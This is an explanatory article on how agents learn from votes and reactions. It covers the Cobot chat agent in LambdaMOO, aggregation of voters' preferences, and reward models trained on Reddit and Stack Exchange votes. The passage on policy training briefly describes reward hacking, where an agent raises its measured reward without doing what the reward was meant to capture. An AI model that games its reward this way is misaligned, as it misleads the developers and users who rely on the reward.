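# How software agents learn from votes, ratings and reactions in online communities

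## How an agent can learn from a community's votes and reactions

A software agent is a program that takes in a situation and chooses what to do next, such as what message to post, question to ask or answer to give. Some agents learn to choose better from people's reactions to their output. In an online community, those reactions are the votes, hearts, thumbs, ratings and replies that users leave as they take part. Users of a text-based chat world trained the first such agent, Cobot, in 2000–2001.

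Agents usually learn from votes and reactions through reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward that rates how good the action was, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. It chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which can be as small as a lookup table or as large as a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature and switches a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first its policy is close to random and the temperature swings widely, but after much trial and error it settles on a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

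### Where the reward comes from

A programmer wrote the thermostat's reward into the environment. This kind of reward costs nothing per use, arrives at every step and always follows the same rule. Games are similar because they already have a score. But nobody can write down a rule that recognises a good joke or a helpful answer.

Developers can instead pay a few people to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then showed them pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. The contractors picked the better clip in each pair, which took them three to five seconds on average, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. To cover the rest,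 the researchers used the contractors' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer. The agent learned from these predictions.

The formula that connects scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option one score, r, and derives the chance that a person prefers option a to option b from the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

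Equal scores give 50%. A score gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit people's choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, so the prediction cannot exceed 95%. They did this because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

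The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

A community of unpaid users is a third source of reward, and a much less orderly one. No one assigns the users a task or explains what the buttons are for. Some of their feedback is explicit, meaning that the user gives it as a judgement, such as a vote or a rating. Some is implicit, meaning that developers infer it from other behaviour, such as a reply or a click on the copy button. This feedback is cheap and comes from the people who use the system, whereas, according to Lambert, professional workforces still generate the preference data for the most popular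 language models. However, the feedback is sparse, since it arrives for a small share of the agent's actions and from a small share of the users. It is also heterogeneous, because the people who give it differ in what they want, how they use the buttons and how honest they are.

### From one vote to a changed policy

For an upvote on an agent's forum answer to change the agent's behaviour, a reader has to see the answer and react to it, a program has to attach the reaction to a particular output and combine it with other people's reactions, and a training algorithm has to change the agent's policy. Errors can enter at each step.

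The votes an answer gets depend on who sees it. A paid labeller judges whatever the experimenter sends, but a forum's audience varies with the topic, the hour and the site's ranking. That audience also leans towards people who already like the forum, since those who disliked it have left. If the site moves popular posts up the page, an early upvote brings more readers and therefore more votes, so the total partly measures how many people saw the answer.

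Few of the people who see an answer react to it, and those who do are seldom a representative sample. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer, of whom 900 are satisfied and 100 are not. If 1% of the satisfied readers upvote it and 4% of the dissatisfied readers downvote it, the answer gets 9 upvotes and 4 downvotes. Approval is then 69% among voters but 90% among all readers. A larger audience does not correct this, because 100,000 similar readers would produce 900 upvotes and 400 downvotes, which is still 69%. Counting silence as disapproval does not help either, since 891 of the 987 silent readers were satisfied. Dividing each vote count by its voting rate would recover the true numbers (9 / 0.01 = 900 and 4 / 0.04 = 100), but the site's records contain only the votes.

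An agent that only has to learn which of two answers is better can tolerate a distortion that affects both equally, because the better answer still scores higher. A distortion that affects one answer more than the other can mislead the agent. Suppose a second answer satisfies only 800 of its 1,000 readers, but on this topic satisfied and dissatisfied readers vote at the same rate of 1%. The answer gets 8 upvotes and 2 downvotes, an approval of 80%, and an agent that uses approval as its reward will learn to prefer this worse answer.

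In real communities, the bias can also run the other way, with dissatisfied people staying silent. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held on eBay in 2002, when buyers and sellers could rate each other. Buyers left feedback on 68% of the auctions, and 99% of it was positive. The researchers looked at how often both partners, one or neither left feedback, and in what order, and estimated that only 78.9% of buyers had been satisfied. Another 20.4% had been mildly dissatisfied and mostly left no feedback, while the 0.7% who were very dissatisfied were more likely to leave it. The estimate depends on a statistical model of who reports what, and no one can check it against the buyers' private opinions. But Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, also describe eBay buyers as less willing to rate after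 a bad experience. Researchers writing for 360info describe the reverse in product reviews, where unhappy buyers are more likely to post and many happy ones don't. It therefore seems unwise to take a correction for this bias from one site and apply it to another.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a user's reaction as Y = Y* × T, where Y is the logged reaction, Y* is 1 if the user liked the response, and T is 1 if the user would act on an opinion on that occasion. A reaction is therefore logged only when both Y* and T are 1. For example, people use the copy button when a factual answer satisfies them, but they rarely copy open conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that counted every uncopied response as a failure would therefore penalise conversation. The paper's method estimates Y* and T for each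 response and assigns a probability to each possible explanation for a missing reaction: the user liked the response but didn't act, disliked it but would have acted if they had liked it, or disliked it and wouldn't have acted either way.

The paper proves that the method is unbiased if those probabilities are right, which is a strong assumption. Its tests used data sets of explicit ratings, with labels hidden by a rule the researchers devised, so they don't show whether real users' silence follows any such rule.

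A program that learns from reactions has to determine what each one refers to. Reinforcement learning theory treats a reward as a judgment of what the agent has just done, but an early experiment found that people do not give rewards that way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. The participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. Although the instructions described these messages as feedback, for eight participants fewer than half of the rewards attached to an object concerned the one Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next.

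Participants also gave more positive rewards than negative ones. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants already favored positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing anything right. Several said in interviews that they thought encouragement worked better. This was a small study of a single task, but a follow-up supported its practical lesson. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to take guidance as well as feedback, and its learning improved significantly on several measures in a second user study.

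On a forum or in a chat window, it can be hard to tell which part of a response a reaction is about. Training for language models usually attaches one reward to a whole response, so an upvote given for the last line also rewards a mistake in the first paragraph. Users' replies are even harder to interpret. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on ordinary chatbot conversations by sorting users' follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction. It found that users often respond angrily when a model has correctly refused a sensitive request, and that correcting for those cases made the reward model markedly better on safety tests. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to use the content of users' replies as well as their tone, which helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

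The agent then needs an aggregation rule to turn many people's judgements into one score. Upvotes minus downvotes favours whatever the most people saw. The share of upvotes removes that advantage, but it ranks an answer with three upvotes out of three above one with 95 out of 100. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices doesn't show whether individuals waver or the crowd is split. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 1 between two answers could mean that every person picks the first answer 73 times in 100, or that 73% of people always pick it and 27% always pick the second. Every aggregation rule also has formal limits.

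Last, the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely and others less likely. For language models, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Lambert writes the goal as the expected reward minus β times the model's distance from that point, so a larger β keeps the model closer to it. Developers add the penalty because the reward only approximates what people want, and training hard on an approximation tends to end in reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up but the agent fails to do what the reward was meant to measure. Fresh feedback is another safeguard. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept their agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

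A community supplies fresh votes, but the voters change along with the agent. Sophie's trainers gave more rewards per action as the session went on, although the researchers had expected them to tire. They also stopped giving object-specific rewards once these seemed to have no effect. Votes from a month ago are reactions to the policy the agent had then, from people who had not yet worked out how it responded to them.

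### Three ways in which voters differ

Even if everyone in a community voted, their votes would conflict, partly because people have different tastes. One reader may want a two-line answer and another the full derivation, so they can vote in opposite directions without either being mistaken. Collecting more votes will not resolve this disagreement. The agent's designer can try to learn each reader's preferences and tailor the output to them, or, when there can be only one output, must decide whose preferences count.

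People with the same opinion may also use the buttons differently. One user may upvote everything worth finishing, while another upvotes only one post in fifty. Some use an upvote to mean "correct", others "thanks" or "I agree". Praise can also reflect local manners. Dellarocas and Wood note that eBay traders customarily wrote excessive compliments after any satisfactory deal, and that most of these comments carried little information. Comparing each vote with the same person's other votes can correct for such habits, but this requires several votes per person, which sparse feedback often does not provide.

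Some votes are cast in bad faith, meaning that they depart from what the voter thinks or serve some purpose other than judging the output. Mild versions appear in the eBay data, where traders who had received a bad rating became more likely to post one in return, and mildly dissatisfied traders tended to withhold criticism from partners who had already praised them. An allowance for random error, like the 10% in the experiment with paid contractors, does not protect against bad faith, because random errors largely cancel out over many votes but the votes of ten accounts with a common purpose do not. The remedy is to identify the dishonest voters and discount or remove them. This is hard because a downvote from a vandal looks the same in the log as one from an honest reader with unusual tastes, and a filter that removes people for disagreeing with the majority will remove both.

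## Cobot, a chat agent trained by the users of LambdaMOO

Cobot learned from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. The world takes the form of a mansion, and its users write the room descriptions and program the objects. Everyone in a room reads the same stream of text. People talk and also act by typing verbs. When someone types "comfort buster", for example, everyone in the room reads that this person is comforting a user named Buster. Users can write their own verbs, so the available gestures change from week to week. In 2000 LambdaMOO had about 5,000 active accounts, and many regulars had known each other for years.

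Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a central public room next to the closet where new guests tend to appear. Five to twenty people were usually there, and someone said or did something roughly every eleven seconds.

A team at AT&T Labs connected Cobot to LambdaMOO in September 1999, with the same standing as a human user. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) describes this early version, which rarely spoke unless someone addressed it. It counted who did what to whom in its presence and answered questions such as "who acts like me". Users directed about 3 of every 1,000 Living Room events at Cobot before it offered this service and more than 50 afterwards, over twice as many as at the next most popular character. Cobot could also chat in a limited way, by matching the words of a remark to sentences in a few long documents, including the Unabomber's manifesto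 and the script of *Planet of the Apes* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006). Users already hugged, kicked and spanked Cobot, although these actions could not yet train it.

On 10 May 2000 the team switched on a version of Cobot that could speak first and learn from the response. The researchers did not want to write rules for when a joke or a new topic was welcome, because they expected such rules to be inaccurate and to become outdated as tastes changed. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) covers the next five months, during which Cobot kept all its older functions.

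### Actions and rewards

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. Four started a topic, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two started a roll call, a local word game in which one user might type "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who felt the same would join in. Cobot built its roll calls from a noun or a verb phrase in somebody's recent remark. Another action commented on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet"), and another introduced two users whom Cobot had never seen interact. The ninth was to do nothing until the next turn, which let Cobot learn to be quiet. The researchers had first tested the software on a separate agent in a private room, partly to find out how often it could talk without annoying LambdaMOO's users, who had little patience with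 chatter from programs.

Users could give explicit feedback at any time by typing "reward" or "punish", which the program converted into positive and negative numbers. The researchers also counted several verbs that users already exchanged to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank". They gave these implicit signals less weight, which was sensible because people often used the verbs playfully, and the same gesture could mean different things from different people. Isbell and colleagues give the example of "zap", a static shock that some users meant as a friendly greeting and others as a sign of extreme displeasure. Cobot also published a list of its favourite "playmates", the users who interacted with it most. Some people competed to climb that list, so they may have hugged Cobot to raise their rank as well as to show approval.

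The program credited all feedback to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken most recently. (The learning algorithm then passed part of the credit back to earlier actions, as such algorithms usually do.) This simple rule could reward the wrong action. If Cobot started a roll call and two minutes later answered somebody's question with an apt line from *Planet of the Apes*, a hug for the answer would count as a reward for the roll call. Users were not told which of Cobot's remarks came from the learning system, and only some could work it out.

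There were many opportunities for such mix-ups. Cobot took 63,123 learned actions in five months, or about one every three and a half minutes if it ran without a break. At the rates the team had measured earlier, the Living Room would have produced nearly 20 other events between actions, including about one in which somebody addressed Cobot.

Teaching Cobot when to stay silent was especially hard under this rule. A user who enjoyed the quiet saw nothing on the screen to reward, so any feedback during a silent turn was probably about something else. The other actions were broad categories, so someone who punished one dull sentence from the *Globe*'s politics page made Cobot less likely to use any sentence from that page.

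### A separate learner for each user

The team's main design decision was to train a separate learner for each user instead of one learner on everybody's feedback. Each user had their own value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each action in each situation, and only that user's feedback changed it. Cobot then combined the policies it had learned for whoever was in the room.

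Isbell and colleagues give three reasons for using separate learners. The most basic is that different people like different things, so Cobot had to take into account who was present. Separate learners built this into the design. A single learner could have received the list of users present as another input, but it would have had to learn that this input mattered more than the rest.

Cobot also had little data to learn from. It received fewer than 700 examples a month, and the researchers feared that people would stop training it unless they soon saw an effect. The number of situations a learner must distinguish grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe them. A list that marks each of roughly 250 users as present or absent has 2^250 possible versions, a 76-digit number, so no learner could encounter more than a tiny fraction of them. A learner that serves only one person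 can leave the list out.

The researchers also expected, correctly, that a few users would do far more training than the rest, and they didn't want those users' tastes to determine how Cobot behaved for everyone. Each user had a separate learner, so a thousand rewards from one person could strongly shape that person's policy without changing anyone else's.

Each learner had its own description of the situation, called its state. This included how busy the user was, how many of the people present were among the user's ten most frequent contacts, which kinds of verbs the user had typed lately, what room Cobot was in, and whether there had just been a roll call. Another feature, the bias, was always on, so it represented the user's tastes regardless of circumstances. The program kept nine weights for each feature, one per action. A positive weight made an action more likely when the feature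 was active, and a negative weight made it less likely. All weights began at zero, so all nine actions were equally likely at first.

The drawback of this design is that nothing Cobot learned from one user helped it with the next. The published description implies at least 17 features, and so more than 150 weights for each user. The average user who gave any feedback gave it on roughly a dozen of Cobot's actions, which is fewer than two reactions for each type of action and far too few to show how someone's tastes vary with who else is in the room.

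### Combining the policies of those present

Isbell and colleagues refer to *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a separate paper by team member Shelton, for the way Cobot mixed these policies. Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that picks a television programme for whoever is in the room. Each resident has a dial for rewarding the system. One resident may turn the dial twice as far as another to express the same pleasure, but should not get twice as much control over the choice of programme.

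If an agent simply adds up its users' rewards, one user can change its behaviour by giving larger rewards. Suppose Ann gives each roll call a reward of 1 and Ben gives each silence a reward of 1, so the two actions tie. If Ben doubles his rewards, an agent that maximises the sum will stay silent whenever both are present, although nobody's tastes have changed. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) makes the same objection to summing several people's reward functions.

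Shelton's remedy is to give each person a fixed budget of votes. In situation x, the probability of action a is

π(x, a) = Σ α_s(x) · v_s(x, a) / Σ α_s(x)

where both sums run over the people present. Here v_s(x, a) is the share of person s's vote that goes to action a, and these shares add up to 1. The other quantity, α_s(x), is how much of the budget person s spends on situation x, and it adds up to 1 over all situations. A person can spend heavily on one situation only by spending less on others.

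In an example with only two situations, a quiet room and a busy one, Ann always votes for roll calls and Ben always votes for silence. Ann cares mostly about the quiet room, so she spends 0.9 of her budget there and 0.1 on the busy one, while Ben spends 0.5 on each. Cobot would start a roll call in the quiet room with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, and in the busy room with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. Doubling every reward that Ben gives would not change either probability.

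A person's vote can differ from their preference, and Shelton shows why this matters when people come and go. Suppose Ann wants only roll calls, Ben now wants half roll calls and half silence, and their votes have equal weight. If Ben votes for what he wants, the average is 75% roll calls, which is too many for him. If he instead rewards only silence until his whole vote goes to silence, the average is the even split he wants. But when Ann leaves the room, only Ben's vote remains, and the agent never starts a roll call.

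Shelton's algorithm therefore stores an estimate of what each person wants and recalculates the votes for each set of people. To make the estimate, it tries different policies, records the average reward each person gives under each one, and fits a preferred policy to these figures. It then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which no one could get a better result by changing their own vote while the others keep theirs. Ben's vote goes to silence when Ann is present and is split evenly when she is absent. Shelton adds that nobody could gain by lying about their true rewards. This seems too strong, because a false report could also change other people's votes, and an equilibrium doesn't protect against that.

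One of Shelton's simulations shows what can go wrong with simpler methods. An agent walks along a corridor with a one-way door at each end, and a passage behind each door leads back to the middle. One source rewards it for going through the left door and the other for going through the right. If the agent adds up the rewards, it has no reason to switch sides and circles through one door forever. If it averages the two ideal policies, it moves left or right at random at every step and spends most of its time near the middle. Under his method, both sources place most of their votes on the middle of the corridor, where their disagreement matters most. The agent picks a side at random there and then walks directly round the loop.

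In another simulation, an agent delivered cargo to several receivers, each of which rewarded only its own deliveries. When Shelton removed one receiver, the agent adjusted its policy without any further learning. Cobot needed this ability because people kept arriving and leaving. But the simulated rewards never tapered off, and the agent practised for 60,000 steps (300 rounds of 200) to learn what amounted to one choice among four moves. Cobot took about as many actions in five months, with nine options and some 250 people, and received feedback on only one action in twenty. Isbell and colleagues describe Cobot's combined policy only as a mixture, so it is uncertain how much of the equilibrium calculation Cobot used in the Living Room.

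### What Cobot learned

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, 254 users rewarded or punished Cobot at least once. Together they gave feedback on 3,171 of its 63,123 actions, or about 5%. Most gave little, with 218 users responding to 20 actions or fewer and only 15 responding to 50 or more. The researchers describe two of the most active users, whom they call User M and User S.

| | User M | User S | Untrained policy |
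|---|---|---|---|
| Actions with feedback from this user | 594 | 69 | 0 |
| Total size of rewards and punishments | 607.63 | 105.93 | 0 |
| Preferred kind of action | Roll calls | Social commentary | None |
| Probability of that kind in the learned policy | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.22 for roll calls, 0.11 for commentary |
| Entropy of the policy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and a policy with entropy H is about as varied as an even choice among e^H actions. That gives nine actions for the untrained policy, about seven for S and barely more than one for M. Cobot's policy for S therefore favoured commentary but remained quite varied, while its policy for M consisted almost entirely of roll calls. M's entropy of 0.03 also means that nearly all of the 0.99 probability of a roll call fell on one of the two types.

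These are the policies for each user alone. If M and S were the only people present and had equal weight, and if the rest of S's policy was spread evenly, Cobot would start a roll call on about 57% of its turns and comment on the room on about 19%. If eight people with untrained policies joined them, roll calls would fall to about 29%, compared with 22% if nobody in the room had a trained policy. M gave feedback on nearly a fifth of all the actions that received any, but would have had only a modest influence in a full room.

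For the vast majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to uniform. Isbell and colleagues suggest that these users gave too little feedback for Cobot to detect strong preferences, and that they may not have had consistent ones. The two explanations can't be separated from the data, because every learner started with a uniform policy and would stay close to it without much feedback, whether its user was indifferent or busy. Under the budget of votes, such a user also counts the same as someone who actively wants all nine actions equally often. Separate learners prevented the keenest trainers from taking over, but those trainers were still the only people who visibly changed what Cobot did.

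The researchers found a few users whose tastes depended on the situation by comparing the nine weights of each feature with the nine weights of the user's bias. If the two sets weren't proportional, the user's tastes changed with the situation rather than just becoming stronger or weaker. By this measure, User O disliked roll calls more after there had been several in a row or when Cobot repeated itself. User C had strong opinions about what Cobot should do when everyone was already trading roll calls. User B rewarded Cobot differently when people who usually talked to B were present, perhaps because B ignored Cobot when friends were around. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was generally alone, trained it there, and seemed to want different things from it than in the Living Room. The researchers knew these people from LambdaMOO and thought the patterns made sense, but they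 call this evidence anecdotal.

### Why the average reward fell

A rising average reward is the usual sign of success in reinforcement learning experiments, but Cobot's average reward fell. The researchers also plotted the total amount of feedback, counting punishments as positive amounts, and that fell too. Users were therefore giving less feedback overall, rather than just replacing rewards with punishments.

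Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations with opposite implications for the agent. One is that users got bored. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and an object that delighted them at first often irritated them later. If so, their preferences were changing, and past rewards were a poor guide to what they currently wanted.

The other explanation is that satisfied users stop giving feedback. Once Cobot behaved as someone wished, that person had no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional lapse. In an invented example, a user who loves roll calls at first gets them on 22% of Cobot's turns and rewards one in five of them, for an average reward of 0.044 per turn. After training, roll calls make up 99% of the turns, but the user rewards only one in fifty. The average reward falls by more than half, to about 0.02, even though Cobot does what the user wants more than four times as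 often.

The researchers' main evidence for this effect is that M and S both gave feedback less often over time, even though Cobot had learned policies that matched their preferences. They may have been content, but they may also have grown bored with training a bot. The published curves for M and S also appear to average over all of Cobot's actions, including those it took while the two were away, so fewer visits would lower the curves too. The trainers of the simulated robot Sophie showed no such decline, but they had a task to finish in a single session, whereas Cobot's trainers had no set task or end date.

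Average reward was a poor measure of Cobot's success, because the decline could mean that users were pleased, bored or absent. A designer who kept the version that earned the most reward per action might well have kept the earliest and least trained one.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers therefore judged Cobot instead by whether it learned what its trainers taught. For M and S, they ranked the nine actions by the average reward the user gave, by their probability in the learned policy, and by how much more often Cobot took them when that user was in the room. The rankings agreed almost perfectly for M and very strongly for S. Cobot's behaviour shifted sharply towards roll calls when M arrived, and its mix of actions became more even again when M left.

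This is real evidence for a narrow claim. The algorithm computed the policy from the rewards, so the two should match if the software works. Cobot also gave weight to M's policy only when M was present, so a shift on M's arrival was part of the design. The method could still have failed if misdirected hugs and rewards credited to the wrong action had obscured M's preferences, or if the other people in the room had outweighed them, but neither happened with this user. The evidence from S is weaker, because 69 events across nine actions average fewer than eight per action. Isbell and colleagues also chose to show two users with clear preferences, and they do not report how lopsided a policy would have become if the same number of rewards had been given at random.

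The experiment could not show whether people enjoyed Cobot more because it learned, since there was no control group. A second Cobot that chose its actions at random would have provided a comparison, as would alternating weeks in which the program ignored all feedback. Nobody could repeat the experiment either, because there was only one LambdaMOO and its users had already met Cobot. Cobot's popularity is not evidence that learning made it more enjoyable, because the large jump in interactions came with the social statistics, before any reinforcement learning took place.

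In their 2006 article, Isbell and colleagues write that some users complained that Cobot had made the Living Room noisier. The team gave users a verb that silenced Cobot for a while, and let certain regulars make it ignore players who were using it to flood the room with text. LambdaMOO also had a "gag" command, which hid all of an object's output from the user who typed the command. Anyone who could not stand Cobot's roll calls could gag it with one line instead of punishing it for weeks, and the learning system would then have recorded no objection.

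## Forum votes as training data on Stack Exchange and Reddit

Cobot had to collect its own feedback and received only a few hundred reactions a month, whereas large forums already hold millions. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Reddit, a collection of thousands of topic communities called subreddits, store the votes users give each other's posts. Developers can train a reward model on these archives before their agent has written anything. But the votes are reactions to human writing, so they don't measure what the same voters would have thought of the agent's writing.

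### What a vote measures

A forum vote is partly a reaction to earlier votes. In an experiment on a social news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave new comments one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or no added vote. The upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. The downvote had little lasting effect because other users tended to cancel it out. Herding, the tendency to follow earlier votes, can combine with rankings that favour popular posts to give two equally good comments very different scores.

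Votes are also a weak guide to the quality of a single comment. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied about 140 million votes on 42 million comments at four news sites: CNN, the political site Breitbart, the games site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. About half of the comments received no votes, and only one in ten received ten or more. The researchers showed 171 comments to paid workers without any information about their writers, and ten workers labelled each comment good or bad. A comment's share of upvotes explained only 12% of the variation in these labels. A simple statistical model that used only the comment's words explained 25%, even though it was trained on the votes on other comments.

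There is good reason to think that forum votes can train an agent, even though the votes on one comment reflect luck, herding and the author's reputation as well as the text. A model that sees only the text can't predict the luck, so over millions of votes it learns which kinds of writing tend to earn approval. This removes only influences unrelated to the text, so if voters reliably prefer long or confident comments, the model will learn that preference too.

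Cheng and colleagues mainly studied whether votes improve the behavior of the people who receive them. They matched pairs of users who had similar histories and had written comments of nearly the same predicted quality, but whose comments had landed in the top and bottom quarters of their site by share of upvotes. They then compared each user's next three comments. Users did not improve significantly after approval, but after disapproval they wrote worse comments, wrote more of them, and downvoted others more often. Users who got no feedback were the most likely to leave.

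Matching can miss unmeasured differences, and the bottom quarter is a relative standard. On Breitbart, where nearly all votes are upvotes, a comment with 95% approval would have counted as badly received. Still, the result contradicts the idea that votes steer writers towards better posts, and it means that a forum's archive won't necessarily improve as votes accumulate. It isn't evidence against training agents on votes, because learning algorithms are designed to shift towards rewarded outputs.

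Votes seem to influence where people write. Das and Lavoie (2014), in *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, fitted a learning model to 174,783 posts and comments by 1,696 Reddit users. It predicted a person's next subreddit better than models that ignored the replies and votes the person had received. People who got more replies in a subreddit returned to it more often. In simulations based on the fitted model, a small group that posted and voted only in one new community could sometimes attract enough others to keep it going. If users move towards subreddits where they are well received, each subreddit gathers an audience with its own tastes, and the same comment can earn very different scores in two of them.

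### From votes to preference pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned both archives into training data for reward models. They were looking for a way to need fewer human comparisons, which are expensive to collect. For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

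The researchers scored each Stack Exchange answer on a logarithmic scale of its upvotes, raised the score if the asker had accepted the answer, and gave −1 to any answer with a negative vote total. They then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one better. Because the logarithm compresses large totals, answers with 6 and 10 upvotes both score 3 and could form a pair only if the asker had accepted one of them. For Reddit, the researchers compared two comments at the same point in a conversation and labelled the one with more upvotes better. They used about 50 hand-picked subreddits and left out comments by bots. This produced 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit, and they added 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

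Askell and colleagues trained reward models first on the forum pairs and then on a small set of judgements for a particular task, such as choosing the better of two summaries. They didn't use the votes as an agent's final reward. The forum stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) when there were only 500 task-specific pairs, but it helped less when there were 5,000.

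Crude good-or-bad labels worked better than the forum's ranking, which surprised some of the researchers. They split each pair "A beats B" into two separate training examples, one labeling A good and the other labeling B bad. On average, this raised accuracy on later tasks by 5% when the model was then trained on 500 task-specific pairs, and by 2% when it was trained on 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model trained on the forum's exact ranking has to unlearn it when a new task ranks texts differently. An experiment with 676 artificial symbols supported this explanation. The more a first ranking differed from a second, the less it helped the model learn the second.

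Researchers usually credit the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) to a 2022 paper by Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta. Its card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lists 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments. Stevens (2023), in *Predicting Helpful Responses*, describes the posts as questions and requests for help in 18 areas, including cooking and legal advice. According to the card, earlier comments tend to score higher because more people have seen them. To address this, the creators kept a pair only when the later comment had the higher score. A successor, Hugging Face's *SHP-2* (2023), extended the collection to Stack Exchange and has between one and ten million examples.

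### Why a later comment with more votes is better evidence

Suppose someone asks on Reddit how to keep a cast-iron pan from rusting. Comment A, posted at 9 a.m., recommends drying the pan on the stove. Comment B, posted at 3 p.m., recommends adding a thin coat of oil as well. The next day, A has 40 points and B has 25. If 1,000 people saw A and only 400 saw B, then A earned 4 points per 100 readers and B earned more than 6, so B was more popular among its readers despite its lower total. Reddit's archive contains votes but no view counts, so nobody can calculate these rates for a real pair. The timing rule therefore leaves the pair out.

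Now suppose the scores are the other way round, with 40 points for B and 25 for A. B has earned more points in less time, so A's head start can't explain the gap. The rule keeps this pair and labels B as preferred. In general, for two comments i and j with posting times t and scores u, it records "i is better than j" only if

t_i > t_j and u_i > u_j

The rule removes the most obvious distortion but leaves others. If 100 people read the thread before 3 p.m. and 5,000 read it afterwards, A's head start gave it very little advantage. B might be ahead because its first reader happened to upvote it and others followed. In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about SHP, someone who helped build the data set cites the experiment with artificial votes and concedes that scores are a biased measure of how much Reddit users like a comment. They argue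 that the direction of the preference is still valid, because the later comment must at some point have overcome the earlier one's advantage. That seems too strong, since there was hardly any advantage to overcome in a thread that got most of its readers late.

The rule also makes the preferred comment the later one in every pair, so a reward model given the posting times could get every answer right without using the text. Removing the times from the input prevents this, but the text may still contain hints that a comment came late, such as "I'm surprised nobody has mentioned oil", and a model could learn to reward such phrases. The rule also means that excellent early answers that stayed on top never appear as winners.

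### What larger collections of votes can teach

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled up the method to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They paired answers that had different net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. They describe no rule about posting times.

Wang, Lin and colleagues chose Stack Exchange after training copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, the question site Quora and Reddit. In a test of predicting which of two chatbot replies a real user had preferred, the Stack Exchange model was right 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The Stack Exchange model also came first on the other four tests. The researchers credit the site's stricter quality control. Its votes may also have a more uniform meaning,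 since people go to Stack Exchange for answers but to Reddit for jokes, news and arguments too.

A wider score gap did not make a pair more useful for training. Training on pairs that differed by one or two votes gave 63.1% on the test of users' choices, while pairs that differed by at least eleven gave 62.5%. Herding could explain why a bigger lead wasn't a clearer sign of quality, since a busy thread magnifies a comment's early lead, but the experiment didn't test this.

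More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot answers with planted errors, and the largest model also got better at recognising correct solutions in mathematics and programming. More data brought no such gains on tests of subjective preference, partly because of answer length. Early in training, the reward model correctly predicted voters' preferences in 82% of the pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where they had chosen the shorter one. It took millions more examples to learn when voters preferred the shorter answer. As its bias towards length faded, it agreed less often with the judges in tests that still favoured long replies.

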